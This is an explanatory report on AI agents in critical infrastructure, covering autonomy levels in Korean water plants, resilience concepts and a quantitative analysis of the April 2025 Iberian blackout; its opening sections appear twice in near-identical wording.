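# Robustness and Resilience of Critical Infrastructure Run by AI Agents

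## What critical infrastructure is and how AI agents control it

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, transport and communications. Governments define it slightly differently. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, use the European Union as their reference and include any physical or virtual asset or system that a society needs to maintain its vital functions. A 2022 EU directive lists eleven sectors, from energy and drinking water to banking, space and food production.

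Critical infrastructure policy began in the early 2000s with protection, which meant finding hazards and keeping them out. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a later shift towards resilience, based on the view that some shocks will get through anyway, and then another as operators adopted AI for monitoring, maintenance and decision support. Some of these AI systems are agents, meaning software that uses a learned model to choose actions towards a goal and can carry them out or recommend them. This broad definition covers both a language model that drafts maintenance orders and a small statistical model that sets a chlorine dose.

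A city water utility shows where such software might be used. The utility draws water from a river, treats it and pumps it to reservoirs above the town. A sensor in the main measures pressure, and a controller beside the pump uses the reading to speed the pump up or slow it down. Operators watch the plant on screens in a control room some kilometres away, while head office sends bills, buys electricity and plans new mains. The sensor, the pump controller and the control-room screens are operational technology (OT), meaning the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Head office uses ordinary office IT. An error in the chlorine controller can make people ill, so it is potentially much more serious than an error in the billing system.

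### From the sensor to head office

Engineers commonly describe this arrangement with the Purdue model, a scheme of numbered levels developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives examples of AI at each level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

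| Purdue level | In the water utility | AI uses in the nine agencies' table |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pressure sensor, valve, pump motor | Readings that train models or reveal large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Pump controller | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens for one process | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
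| 3: site-wide supervision | The archive of past readings, plant-wide scheduling | Predictions of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Head office | AI agents and language models for office workflows, joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

When pressure in a main falls, the reading at level 0 changes. The pump controller at level 1 responds almost at once by a fixed rule, without needing to involve the higher levels. The new pump speed appears in the control room at level 2 and is stored in the archive at level 3. A year later, head office may use the record to decide that the main needs replacing. Commands travel down the levels, and those from higher levels tend to be slower and broader.

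In the table, models act on equipment only at level 1. The models at levels 2 and 3 raise alerts or make recommendations. Language models are typically used in the business layers, where they may process data that the utility has exported from its OT network. The table includes both established and potential uses, so an entry doesn't necessarily mean that AI is already used there.

### Four degrees of authority

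Models at the same level can have different degrees of authority. Suppose the water utility installs a model that calculates how much coagulant (the chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and sink) the river water needs. The utility could give that model any of four degrees of authority.

- **Advising.** The model puts a number on a screen, and an operator decides whether to type it in.
- **Acting after approval.** The software prepares the command but cannot send it until a person accepts it. The usual name for this is a human in the loop.
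- **Acting within limits.** The model changes the dose by itself as long as the dose stays between, say, 10 and 40 milligrams per litre and moves by no more than 2 in five minutes. Anything beyond that goes to a person. This is bounded autonomy.
- **Acting alone.** The model sets whatever dose it computes, and no person has to approve or watch.

In 2024, the Korean company SK ecoplant announced a move from one end of this range to the other. Its existing AI only suggested settings to operators, and the new version would choose and apply them without operator intervention, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of the trade outlet's articles, describes software that works within limits agreed in advance. The software, sold by Emerald AI, turns a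 utility's request for lower demand into power targets for data centres. The utility sets the largest reduction, the minimum notice, and how often and for how long reductions may happen. The data centre sets minimums that protect its essential work.

Sharma and Pursiainen divide the range somewhat differently. They have no separate category for advice, and they split supervision in two. A human "on the loop" watches an autonomous system and can interrupt it, and a human "in command" sets the system's goals and limits. They match modes to tasks. Full automation suits balancing electrical load within milliseconds, because people are too slow. A human on the loop suits steady operation. Restoring service after an outage calls for human approval before each step, since a mistake can do major harm, and a large crisis calls for people in command. Even their fully automated mode keeps preset safety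 constraints and a fallback, a simpler, tested way of operating that takes over when the AI fails.

Sharma and Pursiainen want to keep people involved because AI copes with the kinds of variation found in its training data but may behave unpredictably when something new happens. This is plausible, but they also concede that stress and information overload degrade human judgement in exactly those moments. Handing control back to a person in a crisis is therefore a weak safeguard unless the person has practised, so they ask for substantial spending on simulation and exercises. An advisory model can also effectively gain authority to act without anyone changing a setting, for example when an operator accepts every recommendation for a year.

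### How much AI controls today

Some of the most detailed accounts of AI directly controlling equipment come from South Korean water treatment. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes the system that K-water, the state water company, piloted at its Hwaseong plant. The software reads live measurements, reruns its predictions every one to five minutes, and sets valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules across eight treatment processes. To set the coagulant dose, it first sorts the incoming water into one of ten types by temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity. A regression model then predicts the dose, the plant applies it automatically, and the software adjusts it as new water-quality readings come in. Operators using laboratory tests and reference tables needed more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the river.

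The AI at Hwaseong uses standard machine learning, not a language model. Shin lists random forests, gradient-boosted trees and nearest-neighbour methods, built on one to three years of plant data. The plant still has 25 employees, who work two shifts in teams of four, according to a summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, which calls human involvement in the AI-calculated doses minimal. The AI's control of dosing therefore falls somewhere between acting within limits and acting alone. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, credits the project with cutting power use by 10% and chemical use by 14%.

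The system's spread is harder to establish. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes a plan to cover 43 plants by the end of 2024, and Shin's slides of October 2025 list 43 plants as established. The Blue Dot Network page, which records a certificate issued in late 2025, still describes the expansion to 43 plants as a projection that would save about 9.5 billion won a year. At the exchange rate on Shin's slides, that is $6.8 million, almost exactly the annual saving that Shin lists as an outcome. The two sources seem to report the same estimate, one as a forecast and the other as a result. I think K-water has probably installed much of the equipment, but the number of plants where the software runs all eight processes is uncertain.

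## What critical infrastructure is and how AI agents control it

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, transport and communications. Governments define it slightly differently. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) takes the European Union as its reference and includes any physical or virtual asset or system that a society needs to maintain its vital functions. A 2022 EU directive lists eleven sectors, including energy, drinking water, banking, space and food production.

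Critical infrastructure policy began in the early 2000s with a focus on protection, which meant finding hazards and keeping them out. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a later shift towards resilience, based on the view that some shocks will get through any protection, and then another shift as AI came into use for monitoring, maintenance and decision support. Some of this AI takes the form of agents, which are software that uses a learned model to choose actions towards a goal and can carry them out or recommend them. This definition covers both a language model that drafts maintenance orders and a small statistical model that sets a chlorine dose.

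A city water utility is one place where such software might be used. The utility draws water from a river, treats it and pumps it to reservoirs above the town. A sensor in the main measures pressure, and a controller beside the pump reads the sensor and adjusts the pump's speed. Operators watch the plant on screens in a control room some kilometres away, while staff at head office send out bills, buy electricity and plan new mains. The sensor, the pump controller and the control-room screens are operational technology (OT), meaning the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Head office uses ordinary office IT. An OT error can be far more serious than a wrong bill, because a fault in the controller that doses chlorine, for example, can make people ill.

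### From the sensor to head office

Engineers commonly describe this arrangement with the Purdue model, a scheme of numbered levels developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives examples of AI at each level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

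| Purdue level | In the water utility | AI uses in the nine agencies' table |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pressure sensor, valve, pump motor | Readings that train models or reveal large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Pump controller | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens for one process | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
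| 3: site-wide supervision | Archive of past readings, plant-wide scheduling | Predictions of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Head office | AI agents and language models for office workflows, joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

A fall in pressure first appears as a changed reading at level 0. The pump controller at level 1 responds almost at once by following a fixed rule, without needing to involve the higher levels. Control room operators see the new pump speed at level 2, and the archive at level 3 stores it. A year later, head office may use the record to decide to replace the main. Commands travel down the levels, and those from higher levels tend to be slower and broader.

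In the table, models act on equipment only at level 1. The models at levels 2 and 3 raise alerts or make recommendations. Language models typically stay in the business layers, where they may work on data that the utility has exported from its OT network. The table includes potential uses of AI as well as established ones, so it is not a record of current deployments.

### Four degrees of authority

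Models at the same level can have different authority to act. Suppose the water utility installs a model that calculates how much coagulant, the chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and sink, to add to the river water. If the model may only advise, it displays a dose and an operator decides whether to enter it. If it may act after approval, the software prepares the command but cannot send it until a person accepts it, an arrangement known as a human in the loop.

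The utility could go further and give the model bounded autonomy, which lets it change the dose by itself within set limits. For example, the dose might have to stay between 10 and 40 milligrams per litre and change by no more than 2 milligrams per litre in five minutes. The model refers any change outside these limits to a person. A model that acts alone applies whatever dose it computes, and no person has to approve or watch.

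In 2024, the Korean company SK ecoplant announced a move from one end of this range to the other. According to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*, existing AI only suggested settings to operators, while the new version would choose and apply them without operator intervention. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of the trade outlet's articles, gives an example of limits on Emerald AI's software, which turns a utility's request for lower demand into power targets for data centres. The utility sets the largest reduction, the minimum notice, and how often and how long the events may run. The data centre sets minimum power levels that protect its essential work.

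Sharma and Pursiainen divide the range somewhat differently, with no separate category for advice and two added kinds of supervision. A human "on the loop" watches a system that acts on its own and can interrupt it, and a human "in command" sets the system's goals and limits. Sharma and Pursiainen assign full automation to balancing electrical load within milliseconds, because people are too slow, and a human on the loop to steady running. Restoring service after an outage calls for human approval before the system acts, since a mistake there can do major harm, and a large crisis calls for people in command. Even their fully automated mode keeps preset safety constraints and a fallback, a simpler, tested way of operating that takes over when the AI fails.

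Sharma and Pursiainen want to keep people involved because AI can handle the kinds of variation in its training data but may behave unpredictably when something new happens. This is plausible, but they also concede that stress and information overload impair human judgement at those same moments. Handing control back to a person in a crisis is therefore a weak safeguard unless the person has practised, so they ask for substantial investment in simulation and exercises. A system's degree of autonomy can also increase without anyone changing a setting. For example, an operator who accepts every recommendation for a year without checking has, in effect, given an advisory model authority to act.

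### How much AI controls today

Some of the most detailed accounts of AI directly controlling equipment come from South Korean water treatment. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes a system that K-water, the state water company, piloted at its Hwaseong plant. The software reads live measurements, reruns its predictions every one to five minutes, and sets valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules across eight treatment processes. To set the coagulant dose, it sorts incoming water into one of ten types by temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity. Regression models then predict the dose, the plant applies it automatically, and the software adjusts it as new readings come in. Operators who set the dose using laboratory tests and reference tables needed more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the water.

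Shin lists random forests, gradient-boosted trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which K-water builds from one to three years of plant data. These are all standard machine learning, and none of this requires a language model. According to a summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, Hwaseong has 25 employees, with two shifts and teams of four, and human involvement in the AI-calculated doses is minimal. Dosing there therefore falls somewhere between acting within limits and acting alone. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, credits the project with 10% less power use and 14% less chemical use.

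It is harder to say how far the system has spread. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* gave a plan for 43 plants by the end of 2024, and Shin's slides of October 2025 list 43 plants as established. But the Blue Dot Network page, which records a certificate from late 2025, still describes the expansion to 43 as a projection that would save about 9.5 billion won a year. At the exchange rate on Shin's slides, that is $6.8 million, almost exactly the annual saving Shin lists as an outcome, so the same estimate seems to appear as both a forecast and a result. K-water has probably installed much of the equipment, but it is uncertain how many plants use the software to run all eight processes. Running plants with no staff is still an aim. Park's *K-water AI-first Strategy* (2025) includes the stepwise expansion of unmanned operation in the company's vision for 2030.

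Korean cities are following at different speeds. Daejeon scheduled automatic AI dosing of coagulant at its Wolpyeong plant for full operation from May 2025 (Asia Business Daily, *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*). Busan is at an earlier stage and announced a project in April 2026 to bring autonomous operation to the Myeongjang plant (Busan Metropolitan City, *Mayor Park Heong-joon*, 2026). Its water authority also has a platform on which several AI agents work together, but the city describes the platform's purpose as supporting staff decisions (Busan Metropolitan City, 2026).

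General claims about AI in electricity go further than the documented evidence. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid. In September, however, New York's utility regulator found that the extent of AI in the state's utilities "remains unclear" and ordered them to file a complete inventory, Utility Dive reported. Most of the uses that the regulator and the utilities did name don't involve directly controlling the grid. They include predicting outages and electricity use, freeing up connection capacity for large customers, checking drone pictures for overgrown trees, inspecting equipment and serving customers.

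Such uses can still affect the physical system. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's public power and water utility, is working with Google to improve weather and demand forecasts. Its finance chief told Utility Dive that a one-degree difference in the forecast can change the power the utility needs by about 100 megawatts, and that a shortfall can cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency purchases. The utility also plans to have AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to say which ones.

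Several other reports from 2026 point to more direct control by AI without quite documenting it. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, covers the US energy department's Genesis Mission, which is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026) describes industrial parks whose software continuously balances solar panels, batteries and exchange with the grid. This is based on a statement by the founder of Envision, which supplies the software, and an industrial park is a customer of the grid in any case. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities are held back partly because nobody can audit the output. One expert said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had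 done and why.

Cities have controlled traffic signals automatically for decades. SCOOT, from Britain, and SCATS, from Sydney, use detectors in the road to adjust signal timings continuously, without a person approving each change. Both use optimisation rules written by engineers, not a learned model. Google's Green Light project uses AI to recommend signal timings, which city engineers then accept or reject.

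As of late 2026, chemical dosing and some valve and pump work at a number of Korean water plants can fairly be called "AI-governed". The term fits poorly with the uses most power utilities have disclosed, which are forecasting, inspection and office work. Unmanned water plants and real-time grid management by AI are mainly plans and funded projects. New York's inventory may well identify more uses, and the lack of disclosure about a utility's control room is only weak evidence of whether AI is used there.

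### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is the ability to keep performing under a disturbance, while resilience is the ability to limit a loss of performance, adapt to it and recover from it. A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the disturbance and its size. Resilience matters most when a disturbance exceeds that size. Bastidas Melo's *Resilience in Digitally Mediated Critical Urban Systems* quotes a 2023 definition by Bi, MacAskill and Schooling that refers to extreme events "outside traditional design boundaries". Under this definition, infrastructure should survive such events by reaching a state in which it is safe to fail and then recovering its function.

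Suppose the water utility builds a wall against floods of up to four metres and installs two pumps where one would do. The utility is robust because the taps run normally through every flood below four metres and through the loss of either pump. But it has almost no resilience. If the river reaches 4.2 metres and floods the control room, the utility will struggle to restore service because nobody on the staff has ever worked the valves by hand and replacement electronics take six weeks to arrive.

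A neighbouring town has old pumps that trip in most thunderstorms, and the pressure drops every time. But the crew knows the manual procedure and has the pumps running again within forty minutes, and the hospital keeps its own tank. Here the service is not robust to storms at all, and it is quite resilient to them. Engineers compare such cases with a resilience curve, a graph of service level over time through a disruption. (A system that does better on average when shocks become more variable has a different property again, antifragility.)

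The word resilience has an older ambiguity. In 1973 the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling, in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished two properties that people often confused. He used stability to mean a system's ability to return to a single equilibrium after a disturbance, and resilience to mean its ability to absorb disturbance and persist with the same basic relationships among its parts, even if it never settles. His best-known example is the spruce budworm, an insect whose outbreaks kill large numbers of fir trees in eastern Canada every few decades. The populations swing widely, so the forest has little stability, but it has persisted through repeated outbreaks. Holling later called the two properties engineering resilience and ecological resilience.

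For the water utility, returning to one state would mean getting the pressure in the mains back to its usual 4 bar as quickly as possible. Staying within a workable range would mean that people keep getting safe water, perhaps at half the pressure, from a different river and with a ban on garden hoses. If salt has ruined the old source, the earlier state may never come back, and only the workable range is worth asking about. The difference matters for AI agents because developers commonly train controllers by rewarding them for holding a target. An agent that keeps the pressure very close to 4 bar scores very well on return to a set point, but the utility can learn little from that score about how far conditions can move before the agent loses control.

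### The agent and the infrastructure

An AI agent is resilient if it limits its own errors and recovers when its data are wrong or the conditions are unfamiliar. The infrastructure it helps run is resilient if it keeps supplying its service, such as water, or soon restores it. Either can be resilient when the other is not, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

Suppose a storm washes more mud into the river than the dosing model has ever handled, and the model's output becomes useless. The controller detects that the dose is outside its limits and switches to a fixed setting, which operators then adjust by hand. The reservoirs hold a day's supply in the meantime, and customers don't notice that the agent has failed completely.

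An agent that makes no mistakes by its own measure can still make a water supply more fragile. K-water's energy software, as Shin describes it, saves electricity by working out the minimum pressure that the reservoirs require and scheduling the pumps to match. If that minimum allows too little for a burst main or a large fire, the city is left with too little reserve. A reliable agent can also erode the staff's skills. The nine agencies' list of risks includes operators who rely on AI so heavily that they forget how to run equipment without it, and operators get the least practice when the agent hardly ever fails.

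A high score in a simulation of the agent alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a city should rely on that agent. The answer also depends on the utility's storage, manual procedures and spare parts, and on the other systems it connects to.

### How failures spread

In a cascading failure, each broken part overloads or disables the next. When a power line trips, its current moves to the remaining lines, which heat up and sag, and one of those may trip in turn. In August 2003, a few lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees while faulty alarm software left the control room unaware, and the failures that followed cut off power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. A cascade can also cross from one kind of infrastructure to another. Sharma and Pursiainen note that electricity and communications are often the hubs from which failures spread. Pendleton and colleagues add that infrastructure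 and AI now depend on each other, because AI needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. If a water utility's agent runs in a distant data centre, a power cut may make the agent unavailable just as the pumps stop, and a long water shortage may then threaten the data centre's cooling.

A common-mode failure is the simultaneous failure of many units for the same reason, without any unit having to damage another. Adding spares, the usual remedy, does little to prevent it. Suppose a plant has three dosing controllers, and each fails independently on one day in 100. All three fail together on one day in a million. Now suppose that they run the same software and that a bad update disables all of them on one day in 1,000. The plant then loses all three about a thousand times as often, and a fourth controller with the same software would hardly help. The same reasoning applies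 across plants. If 43 plants use one platform, a single defect could reach them all. A gap in what the models have learned could also affect them all, because one to three years of data will usually miss a flood that comes once in twenty years. Plants that train separate models on their own rivers would share fewer of these gaps, though they would still share the platform and its updates.

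## Measuring resilience: the Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a cascading failure cut off electricity to all of mainland Spain and Portugal, home to more than 50 million people. None of the causes that investigators identified involved an AI agent. Protective devices followed fixed rules, and operators switched other equipment by hand. The blackout is still a good example of how engineers measure the resilience of infrastructure, because investigators timed the collapse to the second and the Spanish grid operator announced through the night how much service it had restored.

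Two weeks after the blackout, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate it. Most came from European grid operators and regulators. ENTSO-E published the panel's final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the panel's finding that many interacting factors, most of them related to voltage control, caused the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

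### How the voltage got out of control

In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Long power lines produce it when they carry little current, so on a mild spring day with low demand the operator needs plenty of equipment absorbing it.

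Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that a plant with a typical power factor setting of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of ordinary power. When such plants cut their output by 500 megawatts (MW), the grid therefore loses about 100 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power absorption, and the voltage rises. Conventional power stations were supposed to respond to the voltage, but several large ones fell short of the requirement. Operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but these had to be connected by hand.

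Spain's grid had little margin for high voltage. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) lines between 380 and 420 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV, and some power plants only had to stay connected up to that level.

In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two bouts of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth between regions. Spanish and French operators damped them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but both measures tended to raise the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, so at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.

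### The last 84 seconds

The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of briefing slides, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the report. They are in Central European Summer Time, one hour ahead of Portugal.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain. Large renewable plants begin cutting their output, by about 500 MW in all |
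| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
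| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, stops |

Each disconnection made the next more likely. The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 units of reactive power, so when they dropped out, the voltage rose at neighbouring plants, and protective relays disconnected those too. These relays cut a plant off when the voltage they measure passes a set value. At Granada the voltage on the 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, which is within even the stricter European range, but relays often measure the voltage inside the plant or its local network, which control room operators may not see. The panel also found that many relays were set too sensitively, and some acted without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

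Operators had 19 seconds between the Granada and Badajoz trips, then about three more before the peninsula lost synchronism with Europe. In that time, somebody would have had to notice the first trip, recognise a voltage problem, choose a reactor and switch it in. According to the final report, as cited by Albustami and Taha, manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that responds automatically could have limited the voltage rise, and the panel recommends automatic control of the reactors. Requiring human approval for each action would also be too slow in such an event, which is a problem for any guidance on AI in industrial control.

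The grid's automatic last defence worked as designed on 28 April, but it was designed for a shortage of power and was nearly useless against the underlying problem, high voltage. When generation falls short, the frequency drops, and the defence system disconnects some customers to restore the balance. On 28 April, disconnecting customers left the lines more lightly loaded and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, which tends to push voltage up further.

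### Two ways back

Spain rebuilt its grid with help from abroad. According to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, the substation at Hernani received power from France at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse. Morocco helped to supply the south. Operators built up islands, sections of grid that run on their own, and then joined them together. According to the log of the Spanish government's committee of analysis, published by La Moncloa, the southern island had to restart at 14:34. Power Magazine lists six areas where attempts to restart from local plants failed. Most of the islands joined up between 17:49 and 19:53. Red Eléctrica had every transmission substation live by 04:00 on 29 April and had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00. The committee counts supply as fully restored at 14:36 that day.

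Portugal had lost 5,900 MW and had to restart its grid without outside power, because Spain, its only neighbour, had none either. Two plants that can start without outside electricity, the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant and the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric plant, each fed a small island, a section of the grid running separately from the rest. INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout* explains that engineers reconnected customers in steps of about 5 MW, later 10 and 30, because going too fast can cause swings in frequency and voltage that shut an island down again. At 18:36 a line from Spain reconnected Portugal to the continental grid, and by 00:22 the whole Portuguese grid was restored.

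### The resilience curve and its area

Spain's resilience curve, the graph of its service level over time, drops almost vertically at 12:33, stays near the bottom through the afternoon and climbs through the night.

The best-known way to turn such a curve into a number comes from earthquake engineering. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed it in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities* (2003). If Q(t) is the percentage of normal service delivered at time t, the loss is

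Loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt,

where the integral runs from the start of the disruption to full recovery. This is the area between the curve and the 100% line. The unit is the percentage-hour, so an hour without any service costs 100, and a larger number is worse.

For Spain, Q can be the share of expected demand that the grid was meeting. It starts at zero because the country lost all 25,638 MW of its load, according to Digital Substation. Most of the later values come from Red Eléctrica's announcements, reported in Enlit's *Spain and Portugal recover from massive power outage* (2025), El Cronista, La Voz de San Justo's *La electricidad volvió progresivamente a España y Portugal tras un apagón masivo* (2025), Primicias' *Apagón en España* (2025) and dpa's *Power supply 99% restored across Spain after major outage* (2025). The calculation assumes that service rose linearly between these values.

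| Time | Demand met | Loss since the previous row (percentage-hours) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:33 | 0% | – | Digital Substation |
| 19:37 | 20% | 636 | Enlit |
| 20:35 | 35.1% | 70 | El Cronista |
| 22:00 | 43% | 86 | Enlit |
| 23:32 | about 50% | 82 | La Moncloa |
| 00:00 | 61.35% | 21 | La Voz de San Justo |
| 04:00 | 87.37% | 103 | Primicias |
| 06:00 | 99.16% | 13 | dpa |
| 07:00 | 99.95% | 0.4 | Red Eléctrica |
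| 14:36 | 100% | 0.2 | La Moncloa |

Between 20:35 and 22:00, for example, the missing share fell from 64.9% to 57%. It averaged about 61% over those 1.42 hours, which gives 86 percentage-hours. The whole column adds up to about 1,010 percentage-hours, equivalent to a total blackout lasting about ten hours. Assuming demand would otherwise have stayed at 25,638 MW, Spain went without roughly 260 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

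The estimate is least certain for the afternoon, because nearly two-thirds of the loss falls in the seven hours before 19:37, for which the calculation has no intermediate figure. Assuming only that service never fell back between announcements, the true total could be anywhere from about 860 to 1,170. The 50% figure for 23:32 is clearly rounded and fits poorly with the 61.35% figure half an hour later, but leaving it out changes the total by only 7. For Portugal, the restoration times give only an upper limit of about 1,180, which assumes that customers came back no later than the grid did.

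The result also depends on what Q measures. At 19:37, 45% of Spain's substations were live, but the grid was meeting only 20% of demand. At 04:00, all the substations were live, but about an eighth of demand was still unmet. A curve of live substations would therefore make the recovery look faster than it was for customers.

### What one number hides

Suppose one city loses all its power for 3 hours and another loses 10% of its power for 30 hours. Both lose 300 percentage-hours. In the first city, trains, traffic lights and lifts all stop together and no district can help another, but freezers stay cold and hospital generators still have fuel when power returns. In the second, nearly everything keeps working.

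The harm from the 10% loss depends on how the cuts are distributed. If the utility rotates them, each household goes without power for three hours and can get a warning beforehand. If the same tenth of households stay dark throughout, their food spoils and any medical equipment they keep at home runs out of battery. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it adds up the hours lost, regardless of who lost them or whether the thirtieth hour does more harm than the first.

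It also gives every megawatt equal weight, whatever the power is used for. During the Iberian blackout, most hospitals kept running on their own generators. But Portuguese television reported that a 77-year-old woman died at home after the battery ran out in her ventilator, which used too little power to make a visible difference to national demand.

### Other ways to score a blackout

Several simpler measures capture some of what the area leaves out. Depth is the largest share of service lost, which was 100% in both countries. It distinguishes a partial failure from a total one, but a total blackout of five minutes would have the same depth as Spain's, which lasted into the night.

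The collapse took 27 seconds from the first large disconnection to the loss of the last link with France, or 84 seconds from the start of the voltage rise. These durations are informative only when compared with the response times of the available controls. A STATCOM, an electronic device that absorbs or supplies reactive power, responds within hundreds of milliseconds, so 27 seconds is ample time for it but hardly any for a control-room operator. The depth and area of the curve do not reflect the speed of collapse. Operators might have been able to stop a collapse that took ten minutes, yet the longer decline would have added very little to the loss of 1,010 percentage-hours.

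Time to recover depends on which milestone counts as recovery. Spain had restored half its demand after 11 hours and all its transmission substations after 15.5. It had passed 99% of demand by 17.5 hours, reached 99.95% after 18.5, and officially completed restoration after 26. Power Magazine gives up to 16 hours for Spain, while *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, gives about 17 for the last supplies. These figures don't necessarily conflict, but comparing two blackouts requires using the same milestone for both.

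Utilities more often report customer-interruption indices, which are based on customers instead of megawatts. SAIFI is the average number of interruptions per customer in a year. SAIDI is the average number of minutes without power per customer in a year, and CAIDI, which is SAIDI divided by SAIFI, is the average length of an interruption. If power returned to Spanish customers in proportion to demand, the blackout added 1 to the country's SAIFI and about 607 minutes to its SAIDI. These minutes are the area of the resilience curve expressed in different units.

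CAIDI, the average length of a customer interruption, can rise when service improves. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 customers, everyone has one ten-minute interruption a year and 100 customers also have a five-hour one, so CAIDI is about 36 minutes. If the utility installs equipment that prevents all the short interruptions, CAIDI rises to 300 minutes, even though nobody is worse off.

A more serious problem is that the headline figure may leave out the worst days, when resilience matters. Under IEEE 1366, the engineering standard for these indices, a day counts as a "major event day" if its SAIDI exceeds e^(α + 2.5β), where α and β are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of daily SAIDI, normally over five years. Utilities may then report those days separately. This is sensible for judging everyday maintenance, since one hurricane would otherwise dominate the figure.

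### Minimum service targets

These measures describe what happened but don't set a standard for what would have been acceptable. In February 2024 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology proposed such a standard in *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience*. Each sector would define minimum delivery objectives, meaning the service it must maintain, or restore within a set time, even when much has gone wrong. The council also wanted operators to track indicators available before a disaster, such as the time needed to restart a system from a complete shutdown.

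Suppose Spain had set three targets: power for every hospital at all times, half of demand restored within 8 hours, and 99% restored within 24 hours. By the figures above, it would have missed the 8-hour target by about three hours and comfortably met the 24-hour target. Checking the hospital target would require separate data, because the share of national demand restored doesn't show which buildings had power. A government could set a similar target for people who depend on medical equipment at home, which would answer the objection about ventilators, at least in principle.

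The targets are hard to choose. A weak system can meet an easy target, while meeting a strict one may cost more than the outages it prevents. Operators also have little reason to do better than the target. Still, publicly debating whether restoring half of demand within 8 hours is good enough seems more useful than debating whether 1,010 percentage-hours is a lot.

### Events that have not happened yet

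Nearly all of these measures score past events, and the next failure may be of a different kind. On 27 April 2025 the Iberian grid had no total blackout of this type on its record and would have scored well. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reported that regional coordination centres had analysed the grid the day before the blackout and found no significant risks. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), Red Eléctrica carried out security assessments on the morning of the blackout and decided that it didn't need to replace an unavailable power station in Andalusia for the rest of the day.

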